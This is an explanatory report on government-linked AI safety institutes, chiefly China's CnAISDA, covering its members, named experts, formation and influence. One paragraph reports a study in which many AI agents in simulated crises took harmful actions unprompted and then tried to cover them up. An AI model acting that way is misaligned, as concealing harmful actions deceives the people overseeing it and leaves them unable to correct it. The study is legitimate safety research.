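# Experts at the core of government-linked AI safety bodies: China and other countries compared

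## What AI safety institutes are and how experts belong to them

An AI safety institute is a government-run or government-backed body that studies, tests for or helps reduce risks from artificial intelligence (AI), whatever its official name. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in the autumn of 2023. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) lists comparable bodies in Australia, Canada, France, India, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore and the European Union. Germany decided in June 2026 to create its own. China launched its counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), in February 2025. Much of the institutes' work concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, though some give more attention to privacy, bias or harmful content.

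A body's official name does not reliably show whether it is an AI safety institute. The British institute is now called the AI Security Institute, the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and the European Union gives the role to its AI Office. Researchers also define these institutes differently. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes an early group of three, in Britain, the United States and Japan. All three were technical bodies inside government, with a clear mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) uses a looser definition: government-backed organisations with a responsibility for reducing AI risks.

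China's CnAISDA is a coalition of existing universities, laboratories and think tanks, so it does not fit the narrower description. It fits the wider one if the government really backs it. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, has publicly confirmed that backing.

### The Bletchley summit

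On 26 October 2023 Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, set out plans to build the ability to test AI models within government, in what he called the world's first AI Safety Institute. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) complained that only the organisations developing AI were testing its safety. He argued that the public should not rely on companies "marking their own homework", and that only governments could properly assess risks to national security. He did not want to rush to regulate, since nobody could yet write good laws for something so poorly understood.

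The UK's AI Safety Institute started with a core of researchers from an existing government taskforce on advanced models. The government announced the taskforce in April 2023 with £100 million in funding, and the taskforce spent the following months hiring researchers. On 2 November, as the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park ended, the government announced in *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* that the taskforce would become the institute and keep its chair, Ian Hogarth.

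The United States had announced its institute the day before, on 1 November, while Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was at Bletchley, according to Nextgov's *Commerce launches new safe AI center* (2023). The institute was to carry out part of an executive order on AI that President Biden had signed two days earlier. The US Department of Commerce put it under the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, and promised to cooperate with similar institutes in "ally and partner nations" (*At the Direction of President Biden*, 2023). China attended the summit and signed its declaration on the risks of frontier AI, but had no institute to announce.

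### Three functions

Araujo and colleagues sort the institutes' work into research, standards and cooperation. All three involve evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. Most evaluations at these institutes test for dangerous abilities. The early British ones tested whether a model could help with a cyberattack, provide expert knowledge of chemistry and biology that could be used for harm, or act on its own in ways people would struggle to control. They also tested whether users could get around the model's safeguards. Testers often loosen a model's safeguards and give it software tools or internet access, because ordinary conditions can hide some of its abilities.

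The institutes' research goes beyond testing. To improve the evidence about safety, the British institute has worked on the "safety case", a structured argument that a given system is safe in a given setting, which a developer could write and an outsider could check. In the institute's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government ruled out declaring any system "safe" and left release decisions to others.

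Work on standards turns methods into guidance others can follow. In July 2024 the American institute issued a draft on preventing the misuse of powerful models, with advice on profiling threats, setting risk thresholds and guarding against theft of the model. Two years later a group of ten institutes completed its first joint guidance for outside evaluators, which AISI, the British institute, described in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance includes advice on choosing a benchmark, keeping the settings of two tests comparable, and repeatedly trying to draw out a model's full ability. Without it, two governments can test the same model and get results that can't be compared.

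That group is also the main vehicle for the third function, international cooperation. It began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, its members dropped "safety" from the name. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* gives the new name as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain coordinates the network, and China is not a member. On 9 November 2026, nine governments and nine companies recognised in the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) that the network can help make test results comparable across countries. Neither the United States nor China signed the declaration.

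A country can divide these functions among several bodies. Before CnAISDA existed, Elmgren and Guest looked for Chinese organisations that did the same work as the British and American institutes (*Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, 2024). They found that a think tank under the industry ministry worked on evaluations, a committee of the national standards body on safety standards, and an institute within Tsinghua University in Beijing on international dialogue.

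Most institutes have no power to give orders. The European AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI law, is the exception. Wählisch points out that if the British institute finds a dangerous ability in a model, it cannot make the company strengthen its safeguards or delay the release. It even needs the company's consent to access the model. Such an institute has to rely on persuasion, so it matters a great deal who its experts are and who usually listens to them.

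### Six ways for an expert to belong

The simplest tie is employment, in which the institute pays experts and assigns their work. Paul Christiano, who pioneered the training of AI models on human feedback, joined the American institute as an employee in 2024. Professors take such posts too. In an early progress report, the British AI Safety Institute announced that Chris Summerfield, a cognitive neuroscientist at Oxford, was joining as a research director. The institute had 23 technical researchers at the time.

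A secondee works at the institute on loan from another employer and normally goes back afterwards. In its institute's founding paper, the UK government thanked the companies and civil society groups that had already offered to lend people, and a UK policy paper from the Bletchley summit set out plans for governments to exchange staff. Secondment brings in recent knowledge of how the leading companies work, but it also means that a tester may have a job waiting at a company whose models the institute tests.

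Some experts represent a member institution, which is an existing university, laboratory or think tank that belongs to a network but keeps its own staff, budget and chain of command. For example, Xu Jia is a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a member of CnAISDA. At a CnAISDA workshop in Shanghai in July 2026, he presented a scheme for grading how mature an organisation's AI safety work is, according to the Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026).

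A named expert is someone a body publicly lists as one of its experts, with or without a defined role. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) counted ten on CnAISDA's website at its launch, none with a stated role. The experts featured on the site have included Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Such a listing is good evidence that a person is connected to the body, but it does not show whether they are paid, how many hours they work or whether they have a vote.

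Advisers are further from an institute's core. A formal adviser is one whose right to advise is set out in a law, a decree or terms of reference. The British institute inherited an External Advisory Board from the taskforce, with members from fields ranging from national security to computer science. The institute's founding paper, which ministers presented to Parliament, gave the board the task of advising the institute but did not oblige the institute to respond.

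An informal adviser has no such document. Officials consult the person because of their standing or personal ties, and can stop at any time. Among the people around CnAISDA, Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice minister of foreign affairs, comes closest to this role. Singer and colleagues did not find her on the association's website in 2025, but she was the one who presented it to the world, at an event in Paris and in a newspaper article. What she tells officials in private is harder to document than her public role.

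One person can have several of these ties at once. Zeng's home institute is a member of CnAISDA, he has appeared on its list of experts, and he sat on the advisory panel of the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review that Britain commissioned at the time of the Bletchley summit. Describing him as "one of China's AI safety experts" therefore leaves it largely unclear what he has the authority to decide and whom he represents at a given time.

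### The secretariat

A secretariat is a standing office with its own staff that runs a body's daily work, answers letters, keeps records and carries out decisions. None of the six ties guarantees that anyone does this work. Secretariat staff might circulate a draft, chase late replies, schedule a call across several time zones, write up the last meeting and pay an invoice. They need not be famous, or even expert in AI.

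The *International AI Safety Report* shows how experts and an institute can divide the work. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, agreed to chair it. Academics were to write it, and a panel with members from the countries at the summit was to advise. The British institute housed the secretariat that supported the chair. When CnAISDA launched, DigiChina could not tell whether it would have a secretariat, and found only that Tsinghua University was the contact point. Singer and colleagues thought the Tsinghua figures around the association might form part of one if it were created.

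### Five questions for sorting any such body

Titles and lists of names reveal little about how a body works. Five questions reveal more.

1. Who employs the experts? The employer sets their tasks and can end their contracts, whatever other titles they hold.
2. Who runs the daily work? It may be a secretariat, a ministry, or a university department doing it on the side.
3. Who pays? Britain promised its institute yearly funding at the taskforce's 2024–25 level for the rest of the decade, provided the need continued. CnAISDA had neither a budget nor dedicated staff of its own when AI Frontiers described it in October 2025.
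4. Who may decide in the body's name? Someone has to be able to sign an agreement, publish a test result or refuse a request. At its launch CnAISDA had announced no director.
5. Who must respond to its advice? Often the answer is nobody. Wählisch presses this point on Germany, which has yet to settle which authority could demand action once its new institute finds a serious threat.

The answers can pull apart. A body may have eminent experts, a ministry's money and no one with authority to sign a letter.

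### Two Chinese words

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". In English, the founding paper for Britain's institute defined AI safety as understanding, preventing and mitigating harms from AI, and AI security as protecting AI systems from attack. When Britain changed "Safety" to "Security" in the institute's name, English speakers read it as a change of purpose, but a Chinese translator could use the same characters for both names.

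In Chinese official language, *anquan* has an even broader meaning, since it is also the word used in "national security" and "cybersecurity". *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) reports that people close to China's regulators told Graylin, after a large AI conference in Shanghai in July 2026, that the working meaning of "safety" was security and control of information. A Chinese official who endorses "AI safety" in translation may therefore be thinking of a model that helps someone make a weapon, a chatbot that discusses forbidden political topics, or both.

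The other word is *wangluo*, "network". CnAISDA's Chinese name translates literally as "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", while its English name has "Association". In English, "association" suggests a charter, officers and voting members, while "network" suggests only that its parts are in touch, which is closer to what CnAISDA has shown of itself so far. The Chinese name also puts development before safety, and the English name reverses the order. Singer and colleagues suspect that each version suits its audience, and that "association" may also have been meant to avoid confusion with the international network of institutes.

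### Four views of experts and the state

People who study these bodies disagree about how experts should be tied to the state and about the purpose of the Chinese arrangement. One view is that well-connected experts give a safety body its influence, because officials already know and trust them. Another is that China's association exists mainly so that the country can take part in international talks on AI risk. A third, which appeared in early form in Sunak's speech, is that governments should employ the experts themselves and do their own testing. A fourth is that a government does better to join its existing research centres under a public office than to build a new agency.

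## Who makes up China's AI safety association and how it was formed

CnAISDA has eight member institutions. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*, an issue of a newsletter from a Beijing organisation that follows Chinese work on AI risk, sorts them into three types:

- universities and research institutes: Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences;
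- state-backed laboratories: the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute;
- think tanks under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology: the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID) and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT).

No AI companies or regulators belong to the association. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which censors online content and wrote the country's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, is not a member. Neither is Technical Committee 260, the standards committee that published China's first AI safety governance framework in September 2024.

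### What each member brings

Peking University has one of China's main research groups on alignment, led by Yang Yaodong. Alignment is the work of keeping AI systems in line with human values and under human control. Zeng Yi, who studies brain-inspired AI and AI ethics, works at the Institute of Automation. According to Beijing Normal University's *Laboratory Profile*, the institute leads a Beijing laboratory on "superalignment", the alignment of systems more capable than people, with Peking University and Beijing Normal University as co-founders.

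BAAI develops AI models and holds an annual conference that brings Chinese and Western researchers together. The city of Beijing and the science ministry backed its creation in November 2018, the South China Morning Post reports, and users around the world have downloaded its open models more than 47 million times. The Shanghai laboratory has done more of the testing. In July 2025, the laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks, along with test results for Chinese and foreign models. The laboratory's testers used Inspect, the British institute's evaluation software, according to AI Frontiers.

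The Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute is less well known, but it has produced notable safety research. In March 2025 its researchers and Xu Wei of Tsinghua published a study of AI agents in simulated wars, pandemics and other high-stakes situations. In 14,400 simulations with 12 leading models, many of the models took harmful actions without any malicious prompt and then tried to cover them up. Models with stronger reasoning often behaved worse.

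CAICT has the closest working relations with industry. In April 2024 it launched an AI safety benchmark with the AI Industry Alliance, a trade body. Most of the benchmark's questions concerned content, data security and ethics, though some concerned hazardous chemicals and hostility to humanity. In December 2024 the alliance announced safety commitments from 17 Chinese companies, and CAICT then asked the companies for details of their safety teams and test data by 15 March 2025. It has since invited companies to register for a first batch of assessments for 2026, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

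It is much less clear why CCID is part of CnAISDA. Singer and colleagues call it the most surprising participant, because it had played only a small part in international talks on AI policy. It does research for the government, gives operational support to industry bodies and offers testing services to the military industry. It is also the lead coordinator for more than twenty organisations, including the China Semiconductor Industry Association. Singer and colleagues suggest that CCID may coordinate and support CnAISDA as it does industry associations, or that it may represent industrial development, to balance the members who worry about safety.

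So far, little evidence supports the coordinating explanation. Tsinghua and the Qi Zhi Institute organised the association's launch in Paris, and three Tsinghua units co-hosted its workshop in Shanghai in July 2026. The counterweight explanation would at least fit the association's name, which includes the word "development". But neither explanation is based on a public statement by CCID or CnAISDA.

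### Tsinghua as the hub

CnAISDA's address and telephone number are at Tsinghua, and two Tsinghua institutes do much of its visible work. The Institute for AI International Governance studies policy. The Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences is a computer science institute whose undergraduate programme, the "Yao Class", supplies founders and researchers to leading Chinese AI companies. A third Tsinghua unit, the Center for International Security and Strategy, has held talks on AI and national security with American think tanks for years.

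The Institute for AI International Governance's *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025) lists six prominent Chinese speakers at the launch. Four were Tsinghua professors, and the other two came from CAICT and from a laboratory of the industry ministry.

Singer and colleagues explain Tsinghua's role partly by the place of universities in Chinese politics. Academics often carry policy ideas to senior leaders, and university presidents are generally Communist Party officials, so leading universities have close ties to the state. Tsinghua also has long-standing partnerships abroad, which are useful for a body meant to deal with foreigners. Running the office does not give Tsinghua authority over the other members.

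### Six people around the association

Andrew Yao (Yao Qizhi) is the association's most eminent scientist. Born in Shanghai, he grew up in Taiwan and studied in the United States, then returned to China late in his career and took Chinese citizenship. He is the only Turing Award winner in China, and Xi Jinping has sent him a public letter of praise. At Tsinghua, a member of CnAISDA, he leads both the Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences and the newer College of AI. He is also dean of the Qi Zhi Institute, another member.

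Yao warns about AI bluntly, in China as well as abroad. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024, he compared advanced AI to "a new species" and warned that if people did nothing, "we are going to be eliminated". He has called for research on AI that could be mathematically proved safe. At the July 2026 workshop, he named the risks of misuse, loss of control over long tasks, and the erosion of human thinking.

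Xue Lan, a policy scholar, is dean of the Institute for AI International Governance. When Singer and colleagues profiled him in 2025, he was also dean of Schwarzman Scholars, a master's programme at Tsinghua with about 80 per cent of its students from outside China. They describe him as an important external adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. He chaired the science ministry's advisory committee that issued ethical norms for AI in 2021, including a call to keep AI under human control at all times. Abroad he is known for some of the same causes as Yao. Both co-authored a 2024 article in *Science* that warned of large-scale misuse and an irreversible loss of human control over AI.

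Fu Ying is a former diplomat and was one of the highest-ranking women in the history of China's foreign ministry. She now leads Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy. She was already working on AI in 2019, when she led the drafting of principles calling for AI to be safe and controllable. Her centre's talks with the Brookings Institution in Washington produced parallel Chinese and American glossaries of AI terms, so that the two sides could tell when they were using a word differently.

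When Fu presented CnAISDA in February 2025, she disagreed with Yoshua Bengio, who has warned that openly releasing the most powerful models could lead to catastrophe. She accepted that open models may be easier to misuse, but argued that their openness makes problems easier to find. China has many of the leading developers of open models, so she was also defending national industry. Four months later, Singer and colleagues could not find her name on the association's website. Yet AI Frontiers described her in October 2025 as the association's main public spokesperson, so the website's list is evidently a poor guide to who speaks for it.

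Zeng Yi has the longest list of international posts. BrainCog's *Advisory and Working Groups* lists his appointments, including those to the United Nations advisory body on AI, two expert groups at UNESCO and one at the World Health Organization. He has also briefed the UN Security Council on AI, warning of possible human extinction. In China he has sat on the national committee for AI governance since 2019 and heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance.

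Zeng does much of his international work outside CnAISDA. Since 2024 he has co-chaired the AI committee of the World Internet Conference, which has the backing of central government ministries. He also leads a safety programme there with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, according to the conference's *Leads of AI Safety and Governance Promotion Program* (2025). In 2025 the two also launched the International Research Network on AI Development and Governance. A foreign institute that wants to work with Zeng therefore has several ways to reach him, but may not know which of these bodies represents China.

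Zhou Bowen's tie to the state is through the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which he directs and which the state funds and supports. He came to AI safety later than Yao or Zeng. His best-known idea, the "AI 45° Law", holds that safety should keep pace with capability, so that a graph of one against the other would be a line at 45 degrees. Staff of his laboratory have joined international dialogues on AI risk. In July 2026, he took part in a safety forum in Shanghai whose speakers included Bengio and Xue.

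Wei Kai directs the AI research institute at CAICT and is therefore the closest of the six to a ministry's everyday work. He is also deputy director of Zeng's institute in Beijing, and all his known posts are in China. He can be confused with Wei Liang, a CAICT vice president who spoke at the Paris launch and is a vice chair of a study group at the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecoms agency.

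### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Several of these people knew each other, and their Western counterparts, from the International Dialogues on AI Safety. This is a track two dialogue, in which experts from different countries meet without formally representing their governments. Yao and Bengio founded it in October 2023 with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu who is now a dean at Tsinghua. The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit, runs the meetings, and participants sign a statement at the end of each one.

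Participants at the Oxford meeting in October 2023 called for coordinated global action on safety research and governance. In Beijing in March 2024, the signatories proposed five "red lines" for AI systems. No system should copy itself without human approval, seek power, help develop weapons, carry out cyberattacks or deceive people. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17*, the signatories in Venice that September called for agreements between national AI safety authorities on preparing for emergencies, a duty on developers to show those authorities that their systems were not crossing the red lines, and international funds for research on safety and verification.

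The Venice plan assumed that each major country would have a national authority for the others to deal with, but China had not designated one at the time. Although the statement did not call for a Chinese institute, it made this gap clear. Yao was one of the conveners.

A fourth meeting followed in Shanghai in 2025 and a fifth in London in 2026. The London statement, which Yao and Zhang both signed, dealt with more immediate dangers. It warned that within a year people with little technical skill would gain some of the cyberattack abilities now limited to states, and that biological misuse would follow soon after, according to the Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences' *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

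CnAISDA members were also involved in the dialogues as institutions. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* describes BAAI as closely involved, and representatives of BAAI, the Shanghai laboratory and the Chinese Academy of Sciences took part in the Venice dialogue.

### Who is on the website

DigiChina counted ten experts on CnAISDA's website, six of whom can be identified from AI Frontiers' October 2025 account. After discussing Yao, Xue and Fu, the account lists Zhou, Wei Kai, Xu Wei and Zeng as "other leaders" featured on the site. Fu may have joined the list by then, but the wording is too vague to be sure, so the table leaves her out.

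| Expert | Main post | Role in the International Dialogues on AI Safety | Other seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | Tsinghua University, dean of two computing and AI units | Co-founder; signed at Oxford, Beijing, Venice and London | Dean of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute |
| Xue Lan | Tsinghua University, dean of the Institute for AI International Governance | Signed two of the first three statements | Former chair of the science ministry's AI governance committee; adviser to the State Council |
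| Xu Wei | Tsinghua University, deputy director of the Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences | None known | None known |
| Zeng Yi | Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Signed several statements | Science ministry's AI governance committee; UN advisory body on AI; UNESCO and World Health Organization expert groups; advisory panel of the *International AI Safety Report*; head of the Beijing institute |
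| Zhou Bowen | Shanghai AI Laboratory, director | None known for him; his laboratory took part in Venice | None known |
| Wei Kai | CAICT, director of its AI research institute | None known | Deputy director of the Beijing institute |

Three of the six work at Tsinghua, where Xu is Yao's deputy. Yao, Xue and Zeng have signed statements from the dialogues. Xue and Zeng have served on the science ministry's committee, and Zeng and Wei Kai run the Beijing institute together. Zhou is the only one with no such personal link to anyone else in the table, at least on the public record.

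Three months before the launch, Elmgren and Guest's *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* suggested seven people who might lead or join a Chinese institute if one appeared. Four of them, Yao, Xue, Zeng and Zhou, are among the six confirmed names. The other three suggestions were Yang Yaodong; Huang Tiejun, who chaired BAAI; and Gao Wen, director of Peng Cheng Lab. Peng Cheng Lab is not a member of the association. It has close links to the Chinese military, which Elmgren and Guest thought could make foreign contacts awkward.

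Their predictions about institutions were even more accurate. The full text of their earlier study, *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, named five Chinese organisations as the most promising partners for foreign institutes: CAICT, the Shanghai laboratory, BAAI, Xue's institute at Tsinghua and Technical Committee 260. All but the last, a standards committee, joined CnAISDA directly or through Tsinghua.

All this suggests that CnAISDA gave a name to an existing circle. Among the known names, it recruited no one from outside to fill a gap. The overlaps are weaker evidence that a single group planned the association together, because China has a limited number of senior people who work on frontier risk and are known abroad, and almost any body on the subject would have had to include some of them. The comparison also leaves out four of the ten names, who could be less closely connected.

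### From a one-sentence statement to rival institutes

Concern about catastrophic risk from AI had been spreading among Chinese technical experts since at least the late 2010s, but the government's early rules mostly addressed other matters, especially recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and politically sensitive content. In May 2023 leading Chinese academics and business figures, including Zeng, joined more than a hundred others around the world in signing a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco. It called for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

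The Oxford dialogue took place that October, the same month China published its Global AI Governance Initiative, which set out its position on international rules for AI. At the Bletchley summit in early November, Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, led a Chinese delegation that included academics. The Chinese participants saw Britain and the United States announce their institutes, and some began to want one for China.

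Singer and colleagues attribute what followed to policy entrepreneurs, people who put their time and reputation into getting a policy adopted. The idea surfaced publicly in June 2024, when Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who campaigns on AI risk, raised it on a panel at BAAI's conference. Several Chinese panellists were enthusiastic. Zeng announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" the same month. In July, Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin publicly argued that China should set up an institute so that it could join the growing international network.

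China had a practical reason to form the association quickly. It had attended the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 but had not signed the statement proposing a network of AI safety institutes. When the network first met in San Francisco that November, individual Chinese experts attended some sessions, but China had no seat.

The Communist Party's Central Committee also took up AI safety at its Third Plenum on 15–18 July 2024, a meeting that sets priorities for the following years. In its decision, the committee called for oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI, and listed the subject alongside natural disasters and other threats to public safety. Campaigners could now cite this wording, but the committee did not specify who would do the work. The text did not mention a Chinese institute, though some observers took it as a promise of one. The official explanation covered jobs, privacy and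 international norms rather than loss of control.

Shanghai and Beijing had already set up their own AI safety bodies, which Elmgren and Guest read as bids for promotion to the national level. On 8 July, departments of the Shanghai government set up the Shanghai AI Safety and Governance Laboratory, a partnership between the Shanghai AI Laboratory's governance centre and a local centre for testing information security. Beijing's city government followed on 3 September with Zeng's institute, which shortened its English name to "Beijing-AISI" and hosted the British institute for a meeting in October.

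September is the better-supported launch date for the Beijing institute. Concordia AI gives 3 September, and DigiChina also gives September. Elmgren and Guest wrote that Zeng had led the institute "as of mid-2024", which suggests June or July. Zeng and his colleagues may well have begun preparing before the launch, which would explain the difference. A description of the institute published by Beijing Normal University gives no founding date but names the city's Bureau of Economy and Information Technology as its supervisor.

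Beijing-AISI lists risk monitoring, evaluations, safeguards, ethics and building safer models among its tasks. Its core research teams come from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Peking University, CAICT, Beijing Normal University and Tsinghua, and it has partnerships with several companies. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025), a review of the previous year, found no news of activity by the institute's rival laboratory in Shanghai after that laboratory was created.

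### Zeng's slide and the Paris launch

In a speech at the United Nations in September 2024, Zeng showed a slide with a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", which he presented as roughly equivalent to an AI safety institute. The network's name is a literal translation of the Chinese name CnAISDA uses now. A website with the same Chinese name was online that month, though it listed no people or member organisations.

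The slide shows that someone had chosen the name and the idea of a network at least five months before the launch, but not who had approved them. In late October and early November, Chinese and foreign experts in Beijing were still saying that China had not announced an institute. Zeng may have been describing a plan that the government later accepted, or putting forward his own candidate in the contest. The second possibility is hard to rule out because of his role in the Beijing institute.

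Elmgren and Guest, writing in November, saw three obstacles to a Chinese AI safety institute. Institutions were competing to lead it. Following a model invented in Britain and the United States might look bad for a country that wanted to lead on AI governance. And China would be embarrassed if it created an institute and the existing members refused it entry. A coalition eased the first problem, because no city or ministry had to lose out to another. The second problem also eased, because Canada, France and India had by then divided their institutes' work among existing organisations, so China no longer had to copy the British design.

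Neither city's institute became a member of CnAISDA, but the Shanghai laboratory behind one bid is a member, and Zeng and Wei Kai, who run the Beijing institute, are named experts. Singer and colleagues see this arrangement as a way for the government to avoid choosing between institutions with competing claims. It also left the local institutes free to continue their work.

CnAISDA held its public launch on 11 February 2025 as an official side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. According to the organisers, more than 60 experts took part and over 140,000 people watched online. Xue chaired the event and introduced the association as China's equivalent of an AI safety institute, which would represent the Chinese side in dealings with institutes abroad. The organisers' report of the day uses the name "China AI Development and Safety Association" in its headline but puts "Safety" before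 "Development" in its last paragraph.

The association also presented a document with six proposals. Under these, the United Nations would have the central role in consultations on AI governance, and safety institutes would share knowledge about common risks. Several proposals deal with severe dangers, including terrorist use of AI and the spread of dangerous models. The English text calls for countries to "set early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity. The Chinese text calls only for early warnings about such systems and does not mention thresholds. The English version is more demanding because setting a threshold means deciding in advance how much risk is too much.

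All six proposals are about international cooperation. None creates an office, a budget or a decision procedure for the association itself.

### Staff, money and backing since the launch

The organisers said in February 2025 that they had set up the association with the Chinese government's support, and Fu Ying made the same claim in her article. But Concordia AI reported in its issue on the first three months of 2025 that no government representative had publicly endorsed the association, although state media had covered the launch widely. A public endorsement would have been easy to arrange, because a Chinese vice premier, Zhang Guoqing, was in Paris for the main summit as Xi's special representative.

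In June 2025, Singer and colleagues still could not establish which part of the government backed the association, though they thought the National Development and Reform Commission might be a sponsor. That October, AI Frontiers reported that a commission official had publicly confirmed government backing. This makes the claim of backing credible, but it does not show that the commission funds or directs the association.

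The few available accounts of the association's resources agree. Singer and colleagues found no separate staff, research teams or budget in June 2025, when the British institute had about £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. AI Frontiers reported the same about the association that October, and added that it had no Chinese-language website. Its members may be covering its costs, since somebody paid for events in Paris and Shanghai, but they have not published any figures. No director has been publicly named either.

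The latest detailed account is the Institute for AI International Governance's report of 22 July 2026 on the association's workshop. It listed the same eight members as at the launch, still called CnAISDA a "collaborative network", and mentioned no director, secretariat or budget. Yao opened the workshop and Xue and Xu gave talks, which suggests that the Tsinghua group still had a leading role.

In 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a new world organisation for cooperation on AI. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that this organisation would replace CnAISDA as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance. It was established in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 as the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with 29 founding countries, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing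 body with 29 founding nations* (2026).

CnAISDA held its workshop in the same city two days later and promised to keep representing China in exchanges with safety institutes. Its members are Chinese research institutions, while the new organisation's members are countries, but the new organisation could still take over much of the diplomacy in time. So far there is no sign that CnAISDA has closed, merged with it, or acquired a budget or a director. The headlines of Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter from August to the end of October 2026 do not mention CnAISDA, though they cover a new safety framework, talks between China and the United States, and a new safety department at the technology company ByteDance.

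## The view that well-connected experts give a safety body its influence

CnAISDA has no known budget, staff or director, yet Singer and colleagues call its creation a significant victory for the people behind it. They expect its real impact to come through its experts and member institutions, which gained political standing from the Paris launch. Their reason is that Chinese professors already have access to senior leaders. Officials have known Andrew Yao and Xue Lan for years, while the head of a new office would have to earn their trust. The experts can also use their part in China's AI diplomacy to press for safety measures at home.

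Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, supports the argument by comparing China with the United States, where technology executives often dominate debates about AI policy. Chinese executives are less interested in shaping public debate and less able to do so, and academics tend to fill the government's advisory bodies.

A coalition also lets the government avoid "picking winners". The Party can decide later who should test models or advise regulators, whereas creating a new national institute would have forced it to choose immediately.

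Singer and colleagues conceded in June 2025 that the association had yet to turn its international standing into safety policy at home, especially rigorous tests of Chinese models. They also described its experts as a minority in an AI policy community concerned mostly with growth.

### Epistemic communities and policy entrepreneurs

Two older ideas from political science help explain how experts might gain influence. One is the "epistemic community", which the American political scientist Peter Haas described in a 1992 article in the journal *International Organization*. This is a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and a policy aim. Haas argued that such communities matter most when leaders face a problem they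 do not understand. The leaders ask for advice, and some advisers win posts in government, where they keep the policy going after public attention has moved on. He had earlier found this pattern around the Mediterranean, where marine scientists and ecologists helped bring governments into a joint plan against pollution.

The signatories of the International Dialogues on AI Safety statements fit much of this description. They agree on what could go wrong with advanced AI and on the need for red lines. But most of the Chinese signatories work in universities, so they lack the government posts that Haas thought made influence lasting.

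The American political scientist John Kingdon popularised the term "policy entrepreneur" in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), a study of how subjects reach the agenda in Washington. He found that problems, proposals and political moods develop separately. A proposal can advance when a crisis or a change of leadership briefly brings the three together, and a policy entrepreneur is someone who has a proposal ready at that moment. Singer and colleagues apply the term to Yao, Xue and Fu Ying.

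Haas's account implies that expert ideas should enter China's official texts when leaders are unsure about AI, and should then stay there. Kingdon's implies that they should enter in bursts, after an outside event has made officials receptive.

### How advice reaches Chinese officials

The most visible channel has been the science ministry's expert committee on AI governance, which Xue chaired and Zeng Yi sits on. The committee can publish principles in its own name, but they are not legally binding and, because they come from a single ministry, do not commit the rest of the government.

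Xue is also an outside adviser to the State Council. This brings him close to the officials above the ministries, but such advice is private, so observers cannot trace it to a decision.

Experts lecture to an even more senior audience at study sessions of the Politburo, the Party's 24 most senior officials. The public sees only a summary of each meeting. Gao Wen, the director of Peng Cheng Lab, led the first session on AI, and Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, briefed the second in April 2025. They have the best-documented access to the top leadership, but neither is among the known names on CnAISDA's list. Gao is, however, also a dean at Peking University, a member institution.

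Standards committees work more slowly, but their texts can acquire legal force. Technical Committee 260 (TC260), which works under the Cyberspace Administration of China, first publishes a general framework of risks. It then lists the technical standards needed to implement the framework and invites organisations to help write each one. Sheehan and Singer (2025) report in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that TC260 published a draft list only four months after its first framework, and that some of the standards, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force within another nine months.

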